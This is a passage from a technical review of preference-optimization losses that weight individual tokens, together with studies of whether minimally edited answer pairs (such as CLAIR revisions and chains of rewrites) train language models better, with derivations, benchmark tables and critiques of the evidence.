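Single gains of this size are weak evidence. The win rates have standard errors of about 1.5 points. In question answering, roughly two thirds of the gain on edited pairs came from one test of 500 questions, where accuracy rose from 56.0 to 60.4 per cent. The evidence for the weights is stronger because all twelve comparisons point the same way. But the weighted loss was also tuned over more settings, which can produce a small advantage by itself. Jiang and colleagues searched three values of $\beta$ for plain DPO, combined those values with five values of $\delta$ for their own loss, and reported the best result for each method.

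The confidence rule did better than having a language model score each token's effect on quality and using those scores as weights on the ordinary pairs. That method raised accuracy by only 0.2 points in question answering and lowered it by 0.1 points in mathematics.

Some of these edits were large. After GPT-4 rewrote the instruction-following data, even the most similar sixth of the pairs had a normalised edit distance of 0.45. When so many tokens differ, giving each one a weight of at least 2 is close to raising $\beta$ overall. The experiment is therefore a fair test of token weights on edited pairs, but not on pairs that differ in only a word or two.

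### Fixed weights for the edited words

Lai and colleagues built their pairs for Chinese-language therapy with autistic children. A therapist should not affirm a child's wrong answer or go along with an evasive change of subject, but language models often do both. The researchers took real dialogue histories, had a language model write a wrong or evasive reply from the child, and sampled the next turn from a model trained for this therapy. If that turn gave in to the child, it became the rejected response, and a model such as GPT-4.1 rewrote it with minimal changes. If it was sound, the editing model made a faulty version instead. An expert then removed unsuitable pairs, leaving 912 for training and 182 for testing.

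The answers on which Lai and colleagues tested their loss were so short that the editor usually changed most of the text, despite instructions to change little. Chosen responses averaged 16 characters and rejected ones 13. Average similarity in the training set, calculated from edit distance, was only 37 per cent. It was 47 per cent where the child had made a factual error and 26 per cent where the child had evaded the question, since returning to the subject takes more rewriting.

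Their loss changes only the rejected response:

$$w^-_t=\begin{cases}\alpha_{\text{diff}}>1 & \text{if the token is in an edited span,}\\ \alpha_{\text{shared}}<1 & \text{if both answers share it.}\end{cases}$$

Besides emphasising the edit, this weighting protects the tokens outside it. Every chosen token keeps a weight of 1, so the shared prefix contributes $\beta(1-\alpha_{\text{shared}})\rho(a\mid x)$ to the margin, and training makes it more likely. The suffix also benefits. With $\alpha_{\text{shared}}$ at 0.5, the net push on "returned" in the earlier example would be $0.1-0.5\times0.4=-0.1$ instead of $-0.3$.

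Plain DPO had the same training pairs, so the comparison isolates the loss. GPT-4.1 judged whether each model avoided giving in to the child on the 182 test dialogues:

| Model | Plain DPO | TD-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-Chinese-8B-Chat | 78.6 | 88.5 |
| Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | 79.7 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 86.8 | 92.3 |

These gains amount to 18, 17 and 10 more acceptable answers. A human expert's judgements gave nearly the same differences. Each rate has a standard error of about three points, so the first two gains are hard to attribute to chance. They are the best evidence that token weights can help even when an editor has already made the pairs.

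It is less clear which weight mattered more. Lai and colleagues found that plain DPO disturbed the shared tokens more and shifted the probability of ending the answer. Both changes accompanied repetitive or overlong output. This suggests that the low weight on shared tokens mattered at least as much as the high weight on edited ones.

Other ways of favouring tokens did worse on the same data. OTPO, which derives weights from a semantic matching of the two answers, scored the same as plain DPO on two of the models and 3.3 points higher on Qwen. ConfPO, which trains on the tokens the model is least confident about, scored between 5 and 17 points lower than plain DPO. Lai and colleagues attribute this to an overlap of only about 60 per cent between low-confidence tokens and those that express giving in. Low confidence is therefore a poor guide to which tokens matter across a whole answer. BMC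 avoids much of this problem by using confidence only where the answers differ.

### Restoring the uncertain tokens

TAB-PO, the method of Fodeh and colleagues, comes closest to the case of a single wrong year. The rejected response is a copy of the correct JSON records with one plausible error, which may be a wrong label, a missing or invented record, or a false link between two items. Experts' notes on ambiguous cases supplied 40 per cent of the pairs. For the rest, the researchers ran their fine-tuned model on held-out data, counted which labels it confused, and inserted errors in proportion to those counts.

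The preference part of the loss is plain DPO. To this TAB-PO adds a log-likelihood term that covers only some chosen tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(m)+\lambda\,\frac{\sum_t g_t\left[-\log\pi_\theta(y^+_t\mid x,y^+_{<t})\right]}{\max\left(1,\sum_t g_t\right)}.$$

The gate $g_t$ is 1 if the model gives the chosen token a probability below a threshold $\tau$, and 0 otherwise. In the standard setting, $\tau$ is 0.87 and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The term directly pushes up the probability of any correct token that falls below 0.87, anywhere in the answer. This includes uncertain tokens in the shared prefix, to which plain DPO gives no direct signal. The term also counters falling token probabilities in the suffix.

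Fodeh and colleagues tested this on their patients' messages and scientific texts, with six Llama and Qwen models of between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. They compared TAB-PO with plain DPO and five of its variants, and averaged three runs. TAB-PO had the best score in 39 of 42 comparisons. With Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the F1 score for the finer message labels was 78.1, against 70.7 for plain DPO, and the score for scientific relations was 46.7, against 39.6. (F1 combines the share of extracted items that are right with the share of right items that the model finds.)

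They also tried token weights in the stricter sense, keeping the log-likelihood term but giving tokens in labels, quoted evidence and links more weight in the preference loss than punctuation and field names. All seven scores of the 3B model rose, by between 0.14 and 1.50 points and by 0.56 on average. Without these weights, TAB-PO was already 3.95 points ahead of plain DPO on average. On pairs that differ very little, restoring uncertain tokens appears to have raised the average score about seven times as much as weighting important ones.

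That comparison has two weaknesses. First, the weights depend on a token's role in the record, not on whether it differs between the answers, so an unchanged label in the suffix also gets extra weight. Second, the log-likelihood term may not explain the whole lead over plain DPO. As $\tau$ falls, the gate selects fewer tokens, so TAB-PO should become more like plain DPO. Yet with $\tau$ at 0.25, TAB-PO scored 61.6 on broad message labels, far below plain DPO (74.8) and the model before preference training (75.1). Perhaps applying the term to only the least likely tokens harms the model. If not, the two runs must have differed in more than this term.

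### Two contrasting models

The gains from the other three methods come from ordinary pairs, so they don't show what weights add once an editor has removed the incidental differences. The formulas do predict what would happen to an edited pair.

TIS-DPO, which Aiwei Liu, Haoping Bai and colleagues published in 2025, estimates a token's value from two helper models. In one version, plain DPO trains the first helper $\pi^+$ on the pairs as labelled and the second helper $\pi^-$ on the same pairs with the labels swapped. A token that $\pi^+$ finds more probable than $\pi^-$ does is presumably a good one. The weight is

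$$w_t=\exp\left(\mu\,\operatorname{clip}\left[\log\frac{\pi^+(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi^-(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},\,-0.5,\,1.5\right]\right),$$

with $\mu$ at 1 in the chosen response and −1 in the rejected one. Clipping keeps the logarithm between the two limits. A clearly good token can therefore count about 4.5 times in the chosen response, and only 0.22 times if it turns up in the rejected one.

In an edited pair, the chosen and rejected terms for the shared prefix therefore no longer cancel. If the two helpers differ by 0.2 nats in favour of a prefix token, its weight is 1.22 in the chosen response and 0.82 in the rejected one, which leaves a net upward push of 0.40 on its probability. If the difference goes against the token, the push is downward. But the helpers learned from the same preference labels by plain DPO, so the weights are only as accurate as plain DPO's credit assignment.

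Dutulescu and colleagues ran this version on 209,000 ordinary pairs with OLMo 3 7B, a model with public weights and training data. Across eleven benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, TIS-DPO averaged 41.34 and plain DPO 41.02. The 0.32-point gain is small for a method that requires training two additional models.

### Weights that change during training

Most schemes set the token weights before training, but *Se-DPO* presents evidence that the important tokens change during training. A token's implicit reward is its own term in the margin, $\hat r_t=\beta\rho_t$. In a plain DPO run on Qwen2.5-1.5B, only 56 per cent of the tokens with the largest implicit rewards early on were still in that group at the end, so weights computed early would soon be out of date.

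Se-DPO therefore recomputes them at each step:

$$c_t=\frac{f(|\hat r_t|,H_t)}{\operatorname{mean}_{t'}f(|\hat r_{t'}|,H_{t'})}.$$

$H_t$ is the entropy of the reference model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty at that position, and $f$ is a tiny neural network trained together with the language model. Dividing by the mean keeps the average weight in each answer at 1. All weights stay at 1 for the first 4 per cent of training, because the implicit rewards are close to zero at the start.

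The choice of inputs comes from a statistical argument. Suppose each implicit reward is a true value $r^*_t$ plus independent noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$. Weights proportional to $|r^*_t|/\sigma_t^2$ then minimise the noise in the margin for a fixed total signal. The size of the implicit reward serves as a proxy for $|r^*_t|$, and entropy serves as a proxy for the noise. Over the second half of training, implicit rewards did vary more where the reference model was less certain, with a rank correlation of 0.86.

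*Se-DPO* also interprets a large weight as loosening the penalty for departing from the reference model at that token. A large weight actually tightens the penalty, because multiplying a log-ratio by $c_t$ is equivalent to replacing $\beta$ with $c_t\beta$. Dutulescu and colleagues describe their own weights as tightening the penalty. A heavily weighted token does get a larger gradient, so its probability may still change faster in a short training run.

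Learning the weights also risks increasing the margin without improving the language model. The network $f$ trains on the same loss as the language model, so it can increase the margin just by moving weight to tokens where the gap is already large.

The reported gains are the largest of the three methods tested on ordinary pairs. For each of the roughly 60,000 pairs, a reward model ranked five answers from the model in training, and the best and worst were used. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rate was 50.6 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, against 40.8 for plain DPO, and 43.3 per cent on Arena-Hard, against 36.2. Answers became about a fifth longer, but the advantage on AlpacaEval 2 was still 9.2 points after correcting for length.

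A version that froze the token weights at the end of the warm-up reached only 41.2 and 38.3 on the same two tests. This is weaker support for changing the weights during training than it appears, because the warm-up ended after 4 per cent of the steps, when the implicit rewards were noisiest. Weights frozen later, or taken from a finished DPO run, would have been a stronger baseline.

Scores on MT-Bench, where a judge rates answers out of ten, fell instead, from 8.2 with plain DPO to 6.9 with Se-DPO. With pairs ranked by a different reward model, they fell from 8.0 to 7.4, and in that run Se-DPO scored 4.5 for reasoning, 4.6 for coding and 3.9 for mathematics. Those scores are disappointing for a method meant to find the tokens that ruin an answer, because a single wrong token does so most often in these subjects.

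In an edited pair, the network gives each prefix token the same raw value in both answers, but dividing by each answer's own mean makes the final weights differ. As with dense DPO, training might then raise or lower the probability of correct words depending on what comes later in the answer, so the effect on the prefix would be hard to predict.

### Sparing useful words in the rejected response

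Dutulescu and colleagues start from the damage that a penalty can do. For each rejected token, GAW-PO computes the gradient $g^-_t$ that would make the token more likely. It takes the inner product of this gradient with the gradient of the paired chosen response, and with the average gradient of all chosen responses in the dataset. The larger of the two products is the score $s_t$. A high score means that suppressing the token would also work against good answers, so the token gets a smaller weight:

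$$w^-_t=\sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right).$$

Every chosen token keeps a weight of 1. The fraction always lies between −1 and 1, so rejected tokens get weights between 0.27 and 0.73. Even the most harmful rejected token keeps less than three quarters of its usual penalty, so the method reduces the total penalty on the rejected response as well as redistributing it among the tokens.

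On the Apollo pair, the scores should single out the edited token. A prefix token has the same gradient in both answers, which tends to give it a high score and a small weight. At the edited position, if 1969 has a probability of 0.7 and 1968 a probability of 0.2, the inner product of their gradients on the output vectors alone is about −0.37 times the squared length of the hidden state, so 1968 would keep more of its penalty. The sign can change if the model gives some third year a high probability. This is a prediction from the formula, and the experiments used ordinary pairs.

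In the main comparison on OLMo 3 7B, with $\beta$ at 0.1, GAW-PO averaged 41.99 over the eleven benchmarks and plain DPO averaged 41.02, but GAW-PO used a learning rate five times as high. When Dutulescu and colleagues gave both methods the higher rate and varied $\beta$, the two behaved similarly at the larger values of $\beta$. Much of the gain may therefore come from the learning rate.

The difference was clearer when $\beta$ was very small. At 0.002, plain DPO lost almost all its ability on the benchmarks, whereas GAW-PO averaged 47.82, higher than plain DPO at any setting. Dutulescu and colleagues then tested whether it mattered which tokens got which weights. With the same weight of 0.489 on every rejected token, the average was 45.73, and with random weights it was 44.46. So most of the improvement came from weakening the rejected response overall, and choosing the weight for each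 token added about two points. More than half of those two points came from one coding benchmark, HumanEval+, where the score was 75.4 with the computed weights and 62.4 with the uniform weight.

### Does plain DPO already find the tokens?

All these methods assume that plain DPO assigns credit badly. In *From r to Q\** (2024), Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues argued that DPO can assign credit to single tokens even though its labels cover whole answers. To illustrate this, they took a summary of a Reddit post about a job interview and made a second version with errors in the salary range and the level of the position. They coloured each token by its implicit reward under a model trained with DPO. The erroneous tokens had visibly lower rewards, and the rewards of the other tokens hardly changed.

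The two summaries form a minimally edited pair, and the example shows that training on whole-answer labels can produce a model that reacts to the edited words. But it covers only one summary, with errors the researchers chose, so it doesn't show how often the lowest rewards fall on the real error or on harmless words. According to *Se-DPO*, other researchers have found that implicit rewards can give undue importance to punctuation and line breaks.

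An example from Jiang and colleagues suggests the opposite. The task was to give five numbers in descending order. Plain DPO gave nearly uniform rewards across both answers, although it scored a few wrong tokens lower, such as a misplaced "13". BMC separated the right and wrong tokens more sharply. But this too is only one example, and the BMC model had trained on edited pairs, so the weights may not explain the difference.

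The objection is stronger for edited pairs than for ordinary ones, because plain DPO already pushes at full strength on the first differing token, so a weight has less to correct there. Testing how well the implicit reward finds errors would require inserting known errors into many answers and counting how often the token with the lowest implicit reward is one of them. The test would also need a simple baseline, such as picking the least probable token, because inserted errors are often improbable.

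## Is the smallness of the edit what helps?

Good results with edited pairs don't by themselves show that small edits are better than large ones, because edited pairs also differ from ordinary pairs in other ways. An editor has to decide what is wrong with an answer and usually writes something better in its place. Both could help a model even if the editor changed every word.

### What a fair test holds fixed

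A fair test of edit size would vary only how much of the text the editor changes, and keep the same prompts, editor, loss, number of pairs and quality gap between the two responses. The editor matters because a more capable one writes higher-quality chosen responses. The quality gap matters because large edits tend to repair more faults, which gives the model more to learn from each pair. The loss matters because DPO ignores the shared prefix and can harm the shared suffix, so it may suit edited pairs less well than another loss.

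The Apollo pair shows how someone could build such a test. In the small version, the editor changes only 1968 to 1969. In the large version, the same editor makes that correction and also rewords the rest: "Apollo 11 touched down on the lunar surface in 1969 and came home four days afterwards". Both versions use the same rejected response and correct one fault. If the small edits then train a better model, the extra rewording must have made the other model worse. Ideally the reworded text would also be about as probable under the model as the original, since that probability may affect preference training too.

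### Revisions by a stronger model

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call their method Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). In 2024 they had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They then prompted GPT-4-turbo to act as a teacher who makes a student's answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, while copying every part that needs no correction. They built three other datasets from the same prompts for comparison.

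| Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response | Distance in characters | Jaccard overlap | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4-turbo's revision | Llama's answer | 1,108 | 43% | 29,000 |
| Judged, on-policy | Better of two Llama answers | Worse of the two | 1,258 | 39% | 32,000 |
| Judged, off-policy | Better of two answers by other models | Worse of the two | 1,203 | 18% | 29,000 |
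| Fresh answers | GPT-4-turbo's own answer | Llama's answer | 1,607 | 24% | 29,000 |

The off-policy distance is low for its overlap because, as D'Oosterlinck and colleagues note, those answers are shorter.

The revisions are fairly large. A distance of 1,108 characters is roughly the length of 180 English words. In one published example, a user asks about a table of five restaurants, and Llama answers that two of them are in Paris when the correct number is three. Changing one digit would fix the error. GPT-4-turbo fixed it, but also reworded most of the answer and added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital. The instruction to be more engaging encourages this kind of rewriting.

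The comparison is fair in some ways, since the four datasets share their prompts and have similar numbers of pairs, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tried every loss on each dataset. But nobody edited the judged pairs or measured the quality gap between the two responses in a pair. That gap is presumably wider between Llama and GPT-4-turbo than between two answers by Llama.

### Losses with an anchor

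DPO controls only the difference between the two responses. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that training should also depend on whether the chosen response is better than what the model already writes. If it is, training should make that response more likely, but otherwise doing so could harm the model. In the off-policy dataset, for example, models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written about 80 per cent of the chosen responses.

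They therefore proposed Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), a family of losses that specify which way each response should move. Write $R^+$ and $R^-$ for $\beta$ times the log-probability ratio of the chosen and rejected response, so that the margin $m$ is $R^+-R^-$. The two main versions are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}}=-\sigma(R^+)+\sigma(R^-),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}}=\sigma(R^+)-\sigma(R^+-R^-).$$

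APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. APO-down lowers both, but lowers the rejected one's more, and is meant for cases where the chosen response is worse than the model's usual answers.

The gradients show what these losses do to an edited pair. Let $\delta(u)=\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, which peaks at 0.25 when $u$ is zero and shrinks as $u$ moves away in either direction. With $g^+$ and $g^-$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, a training step moves the parameters along

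$$\text{APO-zero:}\quad \beta\left[\delta(R^+)\,g^+-\delta(R^-)\,g^-\right],$$

$$\text{APO-down:}\quad \beta\left[\left(\delta(m)-\delta(R^+)\right)g^+-\delta(m)\,g^-\right].$$

At the start of training, $R^+$, $R^-$ and $m$ are all zero. The first APO-zero step therefore has the same direction as the first DPO step and half its size, so it gives the shared text no added protection. The two losses behave differently later in training. Suppose a one-word edit reaches a margin of 2 unevenly, as described earlier, with $R^+$ at 0.16 and $R^-$ at −1.84. APO-zero now gives the chosen gradient a weight of 0.248 and the rejected one 0.118. The gradients on the shared prefix no longer cancel, and training raises the prefix's probability. In the suffix, the net push on "returned" shrinks from −0.3 to −0.09 for each unit of weight on the chosen response.

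APO-down does the reverse. At the first step, the two terms for the chosen response cancel, leaving only a downward push on the rejected response, including the correct words it shares with the chosen one. The weight on the shared prefix is $-\beta\,\delta(R^+)$ throughout training, so APO-down always pushes the prefix down, whereas DPO never pushes on it directly.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues observed that DPO behaved like APO-zero on held-out pairs in the first training steps and like APO-down afterwards. The algebra predicts the initial resemblance to APO-zero.

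### The ranking depends on the loss

The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers drawn from existing benchmarks. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used its June and August 2024 versions, which contain different questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 41.45 and 40.5 per cent on them before this training. Each training run lasted 18 epochs, and a checkpoint was saved after every epoch. The table gives the gain in points for the best checkpoint and the average across all checkpoints. The last column gives the gain in length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over the two checkpoints that did best on MixEval-Hard.

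| Pairs | Loss | June, best | June, mean | August, best | August, mean | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | DPO | 0.55 | −1.68 | 5.05 | 2.77 | 2.65 |
| CLAIR | APO-zero | 7.65 | 2.93 | 5.95 | 4.39 | 5.08 |
| CLAIR | APO-down | −1.05 | −5.22 | −1.20 | −3.61 | −6.30 |
| Judged, on-policy | DPO | 4.00 | 0.56 | 5.20 | 2.71 | 4.98 |
| Judged, on-policy | APO-zero | 4.65 | 0.02 | 5.35 | 2.19 | 5.51 |
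| Judged, on-policy | APO-down | 3.65 | 1.60 | 4.25 | 3.06 | 7.63 |
| Fresh answers | DPO | −5.00 | −6.94 | −3.10 | −4.40 | −2.89 |
| Fresh answers | APO-zero | −1.70 | −2.72 | −4.85 | −12.02 | 0.89 |
| Fresh answers | APO-down | −6.50 | −12.51 | 1.65 | 0.16 | 1.87 |

On the June questions, replacing the on-policy judged pairs with revisions lowered the score by 3.45 points under DPO and raised it by 3.00 under APO-zero. A developer who tried only DPO would have concluded that revising answers was not worth the money. The 7.65-point gain, which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues present as closing 45 per cent of the gap to GPT-4-turbo, therefore came from the combination of data and loss.

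The revisions had a smaller lead on the August questions. Under DPO the two datasets were practically level, and under APO-zero the revisions led by 0.6 points at the best checkpoint. Reporting the best of 18 checkpoints tends to overstate performance because it selects partly for luck on the test, and a score on the 988 June questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The means are less affected by this. With the best loss for each dataset, the revisions' mean score was 1.3 points above that of the on-policy pairs in both months, which is a more consistent lead than the headline figure but a much smaller one.

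On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers without a key, the on-policy pairs instead did better than the revisions under all three losses. Their best gain was 7.63, compared with 5.08 for the revisions. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give more weight to MixEval-Hard, partly because its questions have known answers. They also doubt that AlpacaEval can correct properly for length when a model writes only long answers. Length hardly explains this result, though, because the best on-policy model's answers grew by 386 characters and the best CLAIR model's by 520. The doubt is reasonable for a model whose answers have grown by thousands of characters.

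The June gain also came largely from the 267 questions from TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. The best CLAIR model's score on them rose from 34.3 to 49.2 per cent, which accounts for about 4 of the 7.65 points. Its score on the 231 questions from MMLU, a test of academic subjects, fell from 43.7 to 39.0. On DROP, which tests reading comprehension, its score improved to 58.7, but the best on-policy model reached 64.3.

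### Revisions against fresh answers

GPT-4-turbo's fresh answers provide the closest comparison in this study. GPT-4-turbo also wrote the revisions, and both sets were paired with the same rejected responses, in nearly equal numbers. Yet on the June questions the revisions did better by 5.55 points under DPO and 9.35 under APO-zero.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) offers a rival explanation. It argues that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve, and that a strong contrast helps mainly because it tends to come with better chosen responses. That could explain why the revisions did better than pairs judged from Llama's own answers. It explains less well why the fresh answers did harm, since they should have been about as good as the revisions. Ordinary fine-tuning on the fresh answers raised the June score by 2.45 points, so the harm came from something about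 contrasting them with Llama's answers.

The size of the difference could explain the benefit, but so could a consistent difference in style. In the fresh pairs, every chosen response sounds like GPT-4-turbo and every rejected one like Llama. Huang and Goyal separated the two explanations in an experiment with answers from Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. In one dataset, the Gemma answer was always the chosen response because Gemma is the stronger model. In the other, a reward model labelled each pair individually and chose the Gemma answer about 70 per cent of the time. Both datasets used the same texts, so the average distance was 542 tokens in each. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat won 8.9 per cent of comparisons on Arena-Hard before training, 10.6 per cent after training with the individual labels and 6.7 per cent after training with the fixed ones.

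With the fixed labels, the model picked up Gemma's stylistic habits. Five of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most were parts of emojis, and most of the others were formatting marks. Consistent but irrelevant differences between chosen and rejected responses can therefore do harm even when the amount of changed text stays the same. Revisions keep much of Llama's wording and probably much of its style, which may be why they did better than fresh answers. Small edits are one way to avoid such differences, but mixing the sources of the chosen responses also helps.

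The probabilities during training don't show whether the smallness of the edit helps. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that they moved in much the same way on held-out revisions and held-out fresh answers, even though the resulting models performed very differently. The margin didn't indicate in either case whether the model was learning something useful.

An appendix gives better evidence that the closeness of the revisions helps. The researchers split each pair into two training examples. APO-zero is a sum of one term for each response, so splitting the pairs changes the loss only by a constant. The main change is that the two responses no longer enter the same training step. On the June questions, this reduced the best gain from revisions from 7.65 to 1.40 points, while the gain from on-policy judged pairs barely changed, from 4.65 to 4.35. On the August questions, the gain from revisions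 fell from 5.95 to 3.20, and the gain from judged pairs rose slightly.

When two answers share much of their text, their opposing updates to the shared text largely cancel if both answers are in the same training step. In separate steps, the model first moves one way and then has to move back. The revisions have the most shared text of the four datasets, so splitting the pairs should hurt training on them most, and it did. But these are single runs, and splitting the pairs may also have doubled the number of steps, so either could explain part of the gap.

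### Chains of rewrites

CH-Wang and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with marked spans in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrote its own answers, so the editor's ability stayed constant. GPT-4.1 wrote demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers, and Llama answered them with access to the document. Four annotators marked an average of 4.7 spans that they disliked and 0.5 that they liked per answer, and ticked about four reasons for each. Llama then rewrote the disliked spans from left to right, which produced 277 chains of rewrites with 1,303 steps in total.

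A single step could still be a sizeable edit. The marked spans totaled about 115,000 words and averaged nearly 80 words each, and the model could also adjust the text around them. However, the instructions asked it to keep each rewrite close to the original length.

CH-Wang and colleagues made several kinds of pair from these chains. One kind pairs the original answer with the version after its first edit, another pairs it with the fully rewritten answer, and the stepwise kind pairs each version with the next. Human judges then compared the answers that the trained models gave to 40 new prompts. The results are Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64 per cent. The intervals describe each model's difference from the best one, and the last column comes from an automatic judge with 138 prompts.

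| Training data | Pairs | Human Elo | 95% interval for the difference | Automatic Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| Fine-tuning on full rewrites | none | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
| Ranked pairs | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| First edit only | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
| Steps, cut to equal number | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
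| All steps | 1,303 | 1634 | best model | 1629 |

Every model trained on edits was rated above the one trained on ranked pairs, but their training differed in too many ways for this comparison to show the effect of edit size. Each ranked pair consisted of two separate answers, and its label included none of the annotators' reasons. Training on ranked pairs also started from the original model, while all training on edited pairs started from a model already trained on the full rewrites. That first stage didn't improve the ratings by itself, but it may have made the edits easier to learn from. The loss also differed, because CH-Wang and colleagues tried four losses on each kind of pair and kept the one that did best on validation data, which was DPO for the ranked pairs and APO-down for the edited ones.

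The comparisons among edited pairs are cleaner because they share the editor, the starting model and the loss. The first edit did worse than the full rewrite, by 87 points with human judges and 182 with the automatic one, which is evidence against smaller edits simply being better. The human intervals overlap widely, as expected with 263 comparisons spread over seven models. The automatic judge made 2,898 comparisons, and its interval for the first edit, from −232 to −147, lies entirely below the best model.

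This doesn't show that large edits are better either, because the full rewrite also has a wider quality gap, repairing nearly five faults where the first edit repairs one. Annotators rarely marked the same spans, so a single repair may matter to one reader but not to another. A rewrite that addresses five objections is more likely to address one that other readers share.

The strongest result for small edits is that training on 277 single steps roughly tied with training on 277 full rewrites. The steps contained 277 repairs in total, and the full rewrites contained 1,303. Human ratings favoured the steps by 8 points, while the automatic judge favoured the full rewrites by 15. Small edits may therefore have taught the model more per repair. However, the initial fine-tuning had already shown every model the full rewrites, which makes the comparison less striking.

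The sampled steps did much better than the first edits, which is surprising because both kinds of pair repair one span and there were 277 of each. The steps led by 95 points with human judges and 167 with the automatic one. The pairs differ in the position of the edit and the state of the text around it. After a first edit, the chosen response still contains all the later faults, about 3.7 on average. Later steps start from a partly repaired answer, so their chosen responses are better. First edits also come earliest in the answer and leave the longest suffix, the case in which the gradient analysis predicts the most harm. Sampling only the last step of each chain, or only first edits in answers with a single fault, would help distinguish these explanations.

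### Why the two studies favour different losses

CH-Wang and colleagues report that DPO training on the stepwise pairs could degenerate catastrophically. This fits the concern that training on near-identical pairs lowers the probability of good answers, and it matches the poor June result for DPO on revisions. Both studies suggest that edited pairs need a loss other than DPO, but their results differ on which one. APO-down worked best on the chains of rewrites and worst on the CLAIR revisions, where it left the model below its starting point on all three tests.

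The quality of the chosen responses is a partial explanation. GPT-4-turbo's revisions were probably much better than Llama's own answers, so lowering the revisions' probability made little sense. In the chains, Llama had written both versions and then trained on the final ones, so the chosen responses were closer to what it could already produce. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues say that APO-down suits that situation better.

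It is still surprising that a loss that pushes down the shared prefix works so well on pairs that share most of their text. Short training may be one reason. With batches of four, one pass through 277 pairs takes about 70 steps, which may have been too few for the damage to build up. The CLAIR runs, by comparison, made 18 passes through 29,000 pairs.

### Similar pairs without an editor

Researchers can also vary how close two answers are by selecting them from a pool. Huang and Goyal sampled five answers per prompt and scored each possible pair by

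$$\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1},$$

where $r_\Delta$ is the gap in reward-model score, $e_\Delta$ the edit distance in tokens and $p_\Delta$ the difference in log-probability under the reference model. A high score means much improvement for little change. Across the datasets they tried, the gain on AlpacaEval correlated at −0.51 with edit distance, 0.43 with the reward gap and 0.59 with the combined score.

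These correlations favour small differences, but only between answers that differ in quality. When Huang and Goyal chose the pair with the highest combined score for each prompt, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's win rate rose from 12.6 to 22.4 per cent. When they ignored the reward gap and chose the two closest answers, it reached only 14.8 per cent. Using the reward gap alone gave 24.0 per cent, so edit distance contributed nothing on this test, although it helped slightly on Arena-Hard. Two samples that happen to be nearly alike are usually about equally good, and a model can't learn much from choosing between them.

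Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *REAL*, likewise found that dissimilar answers made better training pairs than similar ones, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They measured similarity by the angle between the answers' averaged hidden states. They attribute the result to labelling errors, which are more common when two answers are hard to tell apart. Such errors are less of a concern with deliberate edits, because an editor who corrects a date already knows which version is better.

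### Matching the quality gap

*A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following* (Kim, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a fair test. Its prompts contain four to six requirements that a program can check, such as a maximum word length or an exact number of exclamation marks. The researchers measured an answer's quality by the number of requirements it met, so they could match the quality gap exactly.

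They made ordinary pairs by sampling 64 independent answers to each prompt. They made a second kind with a tree search, which extends a partial answer in several directions and completes each branch. Both answers in these pairs share the text before the branch. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on each kind, using the same number of pairs and prompts for both, and measured how often the model's answers met every requirement on four tests.

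For training prompts with four or five requirements, the pairs with a shared prefix did better in 53 of 64 comparisons. The benefit shrank as the quality gap grew. The shared prefix added an average of 2.2 points when the chosen response met one more requirement than the rejected one, 0.8 when it met two more, and 0.2 when it met three more.

This pattern supports the original argument for small edits better than any single score in the other studies. If two answers differ in only one respect that matters, incidental differences can easily obscure it, so removing some of them should help. Pairs that differ in three such respects have a strong enough signal without that help. But widening the gap raised scores more than sharing a prefix did. With ordinary pairs whose chosen responses met all four requirements, the IFEval score was 74.1 per cent when the rejected responses met three of them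 and 79.2 per cent when they met one.

Kim and colleagues consider the benefit of shared prefixes too small to justify a tree search in most cases. An editor would produce such pairs with less compute, but the result may not apply to edited text, because the two answers from a tree search continue separately after the branch and so have no shared suffix for DPO to damage.

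## Do edited errors match the model's own errors?

An editor can fix one fault with a small change and still produce a pair that teaches the model little. The model may have been unlikely to make the error in the rejected response, or its real mistake may come earlier in the answer, in words the editor didn't change.

The push on the logits at the first edited token is the same whether the rejected token had a probability of 0.2 or one in a million. But tokens in a real model share parameters, so the choice of error matters. If training changes only the hidden state, the gap between the logits of the chosen token $c$ and some other token $z$ grows in proportion to

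$$\langle w_c-w_z,\;w_c-w_r\rangle,$$

where $w$ stands for a token's output vector and $r$ is the rejected token.

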